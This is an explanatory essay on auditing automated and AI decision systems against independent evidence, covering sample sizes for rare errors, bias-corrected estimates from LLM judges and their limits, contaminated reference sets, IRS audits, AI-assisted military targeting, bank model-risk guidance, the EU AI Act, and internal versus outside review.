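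Rare errors need much larger samples. A margin of 3 points is useless when the error rate is 0.1 per cent, so it makes more sense to ask for a margin that is a fixed share of the rate. This table uses 30 per cent of the rate, which is 3 points when the rate is 10 per cent:

| True error rate | Cases needed | Errors that the sample would contain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 384 | 38 |
| 1% | 4,226 | 42 |
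| 0.1% | 42,642 | 43 |

Precision depends mainly on how many errors the sample contains, and about 40 are needed each time. If one in every 1,000 unflagged cases is a true case that the system missed, a check of 384 unflagged cases has a 68 per cent chance of finding no misses.

Stratified sampling reduces the number of cases that need checking by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose a system leaves 100,000 cases unflagged. Of these, 10,000 scored just below the threshold and include 100 misses, while the other 90,000 include ten. A simple random sample of 4,000 would contain about four or five misses, and the estimated total of 110 would typically be off by about 52. With 2,000 cases from each group, the typical error falls to about 31. A simple random sample would have to be nearly three times as large to be as accurate.

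Analysts then have to count each checked case from the smaller group as five cases and each one from the larger group as 45. The larger group is worth checking even though 2,000 checks there will usually find nothing. It contains the cases in which the system was most confident, and without checking them nobody would learn that a new kind of fraud or disease was getting very low scores.

### Many machine labels and a few true ones

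Expert labels are expensive, while an AI model can label thousands of cases cheaply. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two without trusting the model. The method uses the machine labels to make an estimate, then subtracts their average error, measured on a random sample with true labels:

estimate = average machine label on N unchecked cases − average of (machine label − true label) on n checked cases

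Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot answers correctly. An LLM judge marks 80 per cent of 10,000 answers as correct. People and the judge both grade another 400 random answers:

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge: correct | 288 | 40 |
| Judge: wrong | 8 | 64 |

On these 400 answers, the judge's figure is 82 per cent and the people's is 74 per cent, so the judge overstates accuracy by 8 points. The corrected estimate is 80 − 8 = 72 per cent. Its margin of error is

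1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / n + variance of the judge's labels / N)

which comes to 3.4 points here. The 400 human grades alone would give a margin of 4.3 points, and the company would need about 640 of them to reach 3.4. The judge has therefore saved about 240 human grades, even though it is biased.

The method does not require an accurate judge, but the checked cases must be a random sample of the same kind of answers, and the judge must not have learned from them. If the company checked only answers that customers had complained about, it would measure the judge's error on those answers and apply it to all answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages, and their work extends the idea to medians, regressions and other calculations.

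A bad judge can make the estimate less precise. If the judge in this example tossed a coin for each answer, the margin would grow to 6.6 points, which is wider than the margin from the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the judge's grades by how useful they are. In large samples, a useless judge gets a weight near zero, and the estimate is about as good as one from the human grades alone.

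### At most twice the data

This saving has a limit, which matters most for new AI models that may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied methods that correct a judge's bias using a random sample of true labels. They proved that, however many machine labels are available, the true labels can be worth at most

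1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the chatbot example, ρ is about 0.67, so even unlimited verdicts from the judge would make 400 human grades worth no more than about 730.

They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The true labels are then worth at most twice their number. For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge gives the right verdict on 90, then in the best case the judge catches all ten of the model's mistakes and wrongly rejects ten good answers. Half of its 20 rejections are wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and the true labels are worth at most 1.8 times their number.

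In tests on a multiple-choice benchmark, the gain usually stayed below two, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it judged. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. On a benchmark where experts compared chatbot answers, it was always below two.

A judge that agrees closely with people is still subject to the limit and can still have a large bias. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it could give a model with a true score of 80 per cent anything from 70 to 90, depending on which way its errors go. If its errors go in different directions for different models, it could rank two of them wrongly even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart.

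Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a mathematical proof that software can verify. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a set of true labels could be as informative as one up to four times as large. Stratified sampling can also help, but for leading models it rarely made the labels as informative as a set more than twice as large.

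Other methods try to save more human labels by making assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection into the estimate. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a few underlying skills explain how all models perform and how all judges rate them. With as little as 10 per cent of the human labels, its method recovered rankings for separate categories of task. It also predicted the average scores of some models without any human labels for them. These results are consistent with the factor-of-two limit, which applies to methods that make no such assumption. But the assumption is least safe when a new model fails in a way no earlier model did, which is also when an evaluator most needs true labels.

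### When the reference is wrong too

Choosing cases at random does not guarantee that the answers recorded for them are correct. IRS examiners miss some unreported income, and the agency tries to correct for this by estimating what its best examiner would have found in each audit. According to GAO, the estimated tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals is $145 billion before this correction and $278 billion after it. Nearly half of the corrected estimate is therefore tax that no examiner found.

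The correction works only for errors that some examiners catch and others miss. If none of them can trace a certain type of offshore account, the hypothetical best examiner cannot either. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the usual examiners and generally identified different potential problems. The correction can also overstate unpaid tax if the examiners who report the most of it are sometimes wrong. Larger samples do not remove the need for a correction. B. Erard & Associates' *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data* points out that an earlier programme audited about 50,000 individual returns at a time and still needed a substantial one.

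A reference set is contaminated when its errors are related to those of the system it is meant to check. For example, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that experts scored 15 of the 54 items in its test set for judging code quality, and a model adjusted to match those experts scored the other 39. Suppose a judge agreed with all 39 of the model's labels but only nine of the experts' 15. Its agreement would be 89 per cent overall but only 60 per cent on the expert-scored items. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal the gap.

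Contamination can also make a useful correction look harmful. LLM judges often prefer long answers, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method of removing that preference. The method helped when the reference came from people who did not share the preference. On another dataset, where the reference rankings came from GPT-4, the judge's success at picking the two best answers fell from 0.58 to 0.52 after the correction. GPT-4 itself rewards detail, so one cannot tell from this dataset whether the longer answers were better or the correction removed a bias that GPT-4 shared.

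Comparing two reference sets does not expose bias that both share with the judges to the same degree, because an evaluator who trusts one set will conclude that the other is clean. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) proposes a way to estimate this contamination using at least two judges and two reference sets, without assuming that either set is clean. The method assumes that a single common factor accounts for all the judges' shared errors. Two real panels, one of human raters and one of LLMs from six providers, failed a preliminary check of that assumption, so the method has so far worked only in simulations. It also cannot detect some errors that all the judges share, such as those caused by giving them the same instructions. Evaluators therefore still need to know who or what produced each label.

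### Disputed answers, cost and secrecy

Experts sometimes agree on the facts but disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Two inspectors may both see a cracked tile and differ over whether it is a hygiene problem. More data will not settle this, but evaluators can show how much it affects the system's measured accuracy. Suppose two experts independently grade 100 of a system's decisions. They agree that 80 are right and ten are wrong, and disagree about the other ten. The system's accuracy on these decisions is then between 80 and 90 per cent, depending on whose standard applies. Evaluators should choose the standard before they see the results, or they may pick the one that favours the system.

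A more serious obstacle is that random audits take up the time of many people who have done nothing wrong. The IRS says that many people considered its earlier programme too burdensome, and that three attempts to repeat it in the 1990s failed for lack of support from Congress and others. The agency designed the current programme to be less burdensome. Even so, the sample has shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000. GAO reports that the sample once included more than 2,500 claims for a tax credit for low-income workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. A smaller sample can still give a useful national estimate but too little information about particular groups.

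Some checks are never acceptable. A hospital cannot withhold a proven treatment to find out whether a patient would have died, and an army cannot bomb a random sample of buildings to test its target list. But both can investigate cases without acting on them. A silent trial, or fresh imagery of randomly chosen targets, gives less certain evidence than seeing the outcome, though it can still reveal errors.

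Secrecy limits who can see the cases, but it does not prevent random selection or blind checking. Tax returns are confidential, yet TIGTA could inspect the selection programs, compare the reruns with the original samples and publish its findings without identifying anyone. A military or commercial organisation could do something similar. An outside body would choose the random seed after the organisation had fixed its list of cases, cleared staff would check the selected cases without seeing the system's output, and the organisation would publish the number of errors. Outsiders would still have to trust the staff's judgements, but the organisation could no longer choose which cases to check.

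## Who is allowed to check, and what do the rules require?

Independent evidence can prevent an error only if it reaches someone with the authority to change the decision. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target had no formal part in approving it, and the analyst who recorded changes at the Minab school had no link to the target database. In both cases, somebody in the organisation knew more than the people who approved the strike.

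A rough formula separates the two things a reviewer needs:

errors prevented = errors × share that the reviewer detects × share of objections that stop the decision

Suppose a target list contains 20 errors. Reviewers who can veto any target but see only the database behind the list might detect two errors and stop both. Reviewers with fresh imagery but no veto might detect 16, but they would also stop only two if commanders accept one objection in eight. Reviewers with both the imagery and a veto would stop 16.

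Objecting gets harder as work on a target accumulates. Lindsay, who described circular reporting in the Kosovo war, later studied special operations targeting in Iraq. As *Kill Chain* recounts, he found that staff had more ways to build up a target than to check how well they had built it. They also became reluctant to ask whether someone was really an enemy, because producing targets was how they took part in the hunt.

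Faster targeting also leaves fewer people to object. According to the same essay, about 2,000 people worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and in later exercises 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume. If each person who sees a target has a 1 per cent chance of knowing something that contradicts it, the chance that at least one person knows is 39 per cent with 50 people but only 3 per cent with three.

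### British-led shifts in the 2003 Iraq war

A 2003 study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe described what happened when some of the officers in charge were more willing to wait. It was about time-sensitive targets, which appear suddenly and must be dealt with sooner than the usual planning cycle of 24 to 72 hours allows. Fyfe had been a senior duty officer in the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia during the invasion. According to the bookseller Barnes & Noble's description of the study, he drew on draft lessons, interviews and his own dealings with the targeting team.

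Royal Air Force officers led some of the centre's shifts, which had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. *Kill Chain* recounts that American leaders pressed ahead, but on numerous occasions the British officer in charge kept the operation from moving too fast. Fyfe thought the British officers' "more reserved, conservative personalities" had a good effect on the sometimes chaotic pace.

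Fyfe credited the officers' caution, not better intelligence. But the officers were also in charge, so their doubts could delay a strike. An equally cautious analyst with no authority might not have changed the outcome.

The comparison cannot prove that caution caused the better record. The stricter British rules of engagement may have prevented some of the riskiest strikes whoever was in charge, and the targets may have been easier. Fyfe also described the officers' temperament after he knew how the shifts had turned out.

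Chance is another possible explanation, because friendly-fire incidents are rare. If British officers led a third of the shifts and there were three incidents in the whole campaign, the probability that none happened on a British-led shift would be about 30 per cent, or (2/3)³.

The strikes that British officers stopped or delayed would be a better test. If later evidence showed that many of those targets were civilian or friendly, the officers' caution prevented real mistakes. If it showed that nearly all were enemy launchers that escaped, their caution did harm that does not appear in the incident record.

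British forces have also sought faster targeting. In 2025 they tried out Project ASGARD, a prototype system that its backers said could cut the targeting process from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

### What US bank regulators ask for

American bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for review with authority behind it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, says that challengers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed.

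The regulators also recommend comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. This is much better than comparing them with the model's own records, but a model that wrongly rejects reliable applicants could still pass because of selective labels.

The guidance also advises banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same data or assumptions. This matters when a bank validates one model by benchmarking it against another, which the guidance mentions as a practical option for some models. Two credit models built on the same faulty records may agree closely and both be wrong.

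The guidance is flexible about who should do the checking. The quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on which part of the organisation the reviewers work in, though banks should watch for conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. Banks normally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent business need requires using it sooner, they should take extra care, for example by limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

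The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance replaces a version from 2011. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). In 2025 it had already told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year.

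The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing, so banks must work out their own controls for them. It covers a conventional credit score, but not an LLM that summarises the applicant's file for a loan officer, even if the officer relies on the summary to check the score. In April the OCC said the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

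### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is binding and explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must prevent "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, or make this as unlikely as they can. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops.

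A credit-scoring system that keeps updating itself from the repayments of people it accepted would be a clear example. A less clear case is hospital software that never changes after release but drafts patient records that the developer later uses to test it. On a plain reading, this provision would not apply because the software has stopped learning, even though its outputs contaminate the test.

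A passage in the Act on biased data also warns of outputs that influence later inputs. In the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this warning is not limited to systems that keep learning. But both passages are about what goes into a system, so a developer could follow them and still check the system's outputs against a poor reference standard.

The EU has also given companies more time to prepare. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including systems used in credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

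The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as software that recommends targets to an army.

### The duty to verify a target

Armies have a separate duty under the law of armed conflict. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf (2025) points out in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the rule is probably also part of customary law. It would then also bind countries that have not ratified the protocol, such as the United States.

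Wolf applies the rule to decision support by dividing targeting into stages. The examples in this table are only illustrations:

| Stage | Example of a decision | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Members of an armed group are lawful targets | The definition includes civilian officials |
| Choice of method | Software will identify the members | Nobody has tested it on this population |
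| Choice of features | Frequent calls to a commander suggest membership | The commander's landlord also calls often |
| Classification | This person is a member | The phone now belongs to someone else |
| Location | The person is in this building | The phone is there but its owner is not |

Most earlier writing focused on the human operator at the end, asking how much time operators had or how much they trusted the software. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. In the landlord's case, an operator who checks the phone records will find that he did call the commander, and will approve him. To find the mistake, someone has to question the choice of features or test those features on people whose status is already known.

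Wolf uses Lavender as his example, while warning that the facts are disputed. *+972 Magazine* reported that operators checked only that each person named was a man. If 1,000 people were wrongly on the list and 50 of them were women, even a check that identified everyone's sex correctly would remove only the 50 women and leave 950 men, missing 95 per cent of the errors.

Israel and some scholars reply that critics should look at the whole targeting process, in which officers verify targets as they would without AI. That is a good answer if ordinary verification brings in new evidence, which it did not do in Belgrade.

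What counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, including how much time commanders have. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot choose a faster system and then use lack of time to excuse skipping checks. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that technology can raise the legal standard by making more precautions feasible. On that view, once software can easily compare thousands of targets with public business listings, an army may have a duty to do so.

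These are interpretations, and the quoted rule does not mention independent evidence. Still, a duty to verify would accomplish little if an officer could meet it by reading the same database entry twice.

### Testing before use

In its briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that the battlefield has become the testing ground. Simulations and trials cover only some of the conditions a system will face in use, and data from one war may be a poor guide to the next. Withdrawing a faulty system afterwards does not help the people it has already harmed.

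The organisation calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states can ensure, among other things, that people keep meaningful control and that the systems are reliable and traceable. It also wants states to disclose what part AI plays in their attacks.

One American experiment supports the demand for realistic tests. In 2021 a targeting system the US Air Force was testing was right only about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, though its own confidence rating was 90 per cent, according to Air Force Times. A general said the system had been trained on the wrong data. Anyone who had used the system's confidence to check its accuracy would have been badly misled.

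The case for a moratorium also depends on how well people do without AI. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. This supports caution, but the Maven figure is old and the software has changed since. It would also be more useful to compare analysts with and without Maven than to compare Maven with analysts.

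Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a professor of international law, want tests of the whole arrangement, including the data, the screen, the operators and the pace of work. They argue that AI companies mostly test language models in controlled conditions, which reveals little about how an officer with seconds to decide will act. They also want states to have to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, so that outsiders don't have to prove harm afterwards.

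### Fewer people to investigate harm

The Pentagon has been cutting the staff who might do some of this work. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had roughly 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year, according to an official report that Shoker and Dorsey cite. Air Force Times, citing Politico, puts the centre's cut at about 90 per cent, possibly because it refers to a different date. It also reports that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties shrank from ten people to one.

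Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has described safety and legal practices as "operational risks". The concern is serious, because an enemy missile launcher may fire while officers are still reviewing the strike. That is a reason for fast review before an attack, but a much weaker reason for cutting the people who investigate afterwards, when the launcher is no longer a threat.

The Pentagon also says that its software now does some of the work faster. The centre added a layer of information about civilians to Maven, and in an Army exercise an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified the claim, and that saving time is different from improving accuracy. To find out whether the assistant protects civilians, someone would have to count the schools and clinics it missed.

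Cutting investigators can also make the record of civilian harm look better. Suppose each investigator can check 20 reports a month, and one report in ten proves correct. Cutting the team from ten investigators to one would reduce confirmed cases from 20 a month to two, a fall of 90 per cent, without any change in the strikes.

### Inside or outside?

Internal checkers have large advantages. They can see classified intelligence or confidential loan files, they know how the system works, and they can act before the military strikes or the bank rejects the applicant. Outside investigators such as Airwars usually start after the damage is done. Organisations can also find serious faults in their own systems, as the Air Force did in its 2021 experiment.

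But internal checkers often use the same databases as the people they check, and they work for the same bosses. The cuts at the Pentagon show that an organisation can also remove its own checkers, whatever their expertise or legal authority.

Outside checkers are not necessarily independent either. ShotSpotter's maker paid auditors who worked from the company's own list of errors. A campaign group may have better evidence but look mainly for cases of harm, so it learns little about how often a system is right. Both kinds of checker also depend on the organisation for access to anything secret.

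It is probably better to use both internal and outside reviewers, at different times. Internal reviewers are best placed to act before a decision takes effect, if they have current outside evidence and the power to stop it. Afterwards, an outside body with guaranteed access can choose which cases to check and publish the error rate, much as the inspector general did with the IRS's random samples.

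An outside audit could also show why internal review failed. Suppose it finds 20 wrong targets. If reviewers had objected to 15 of them and commanders overruled 12 of those objections, the reviewers needed more authority. If they had objected to only two, they needed better evidence. Auditors can tell the difference only if someone recorded each objection at the time, because after a disaster many people will remember having doubts, whether or not they raised them.
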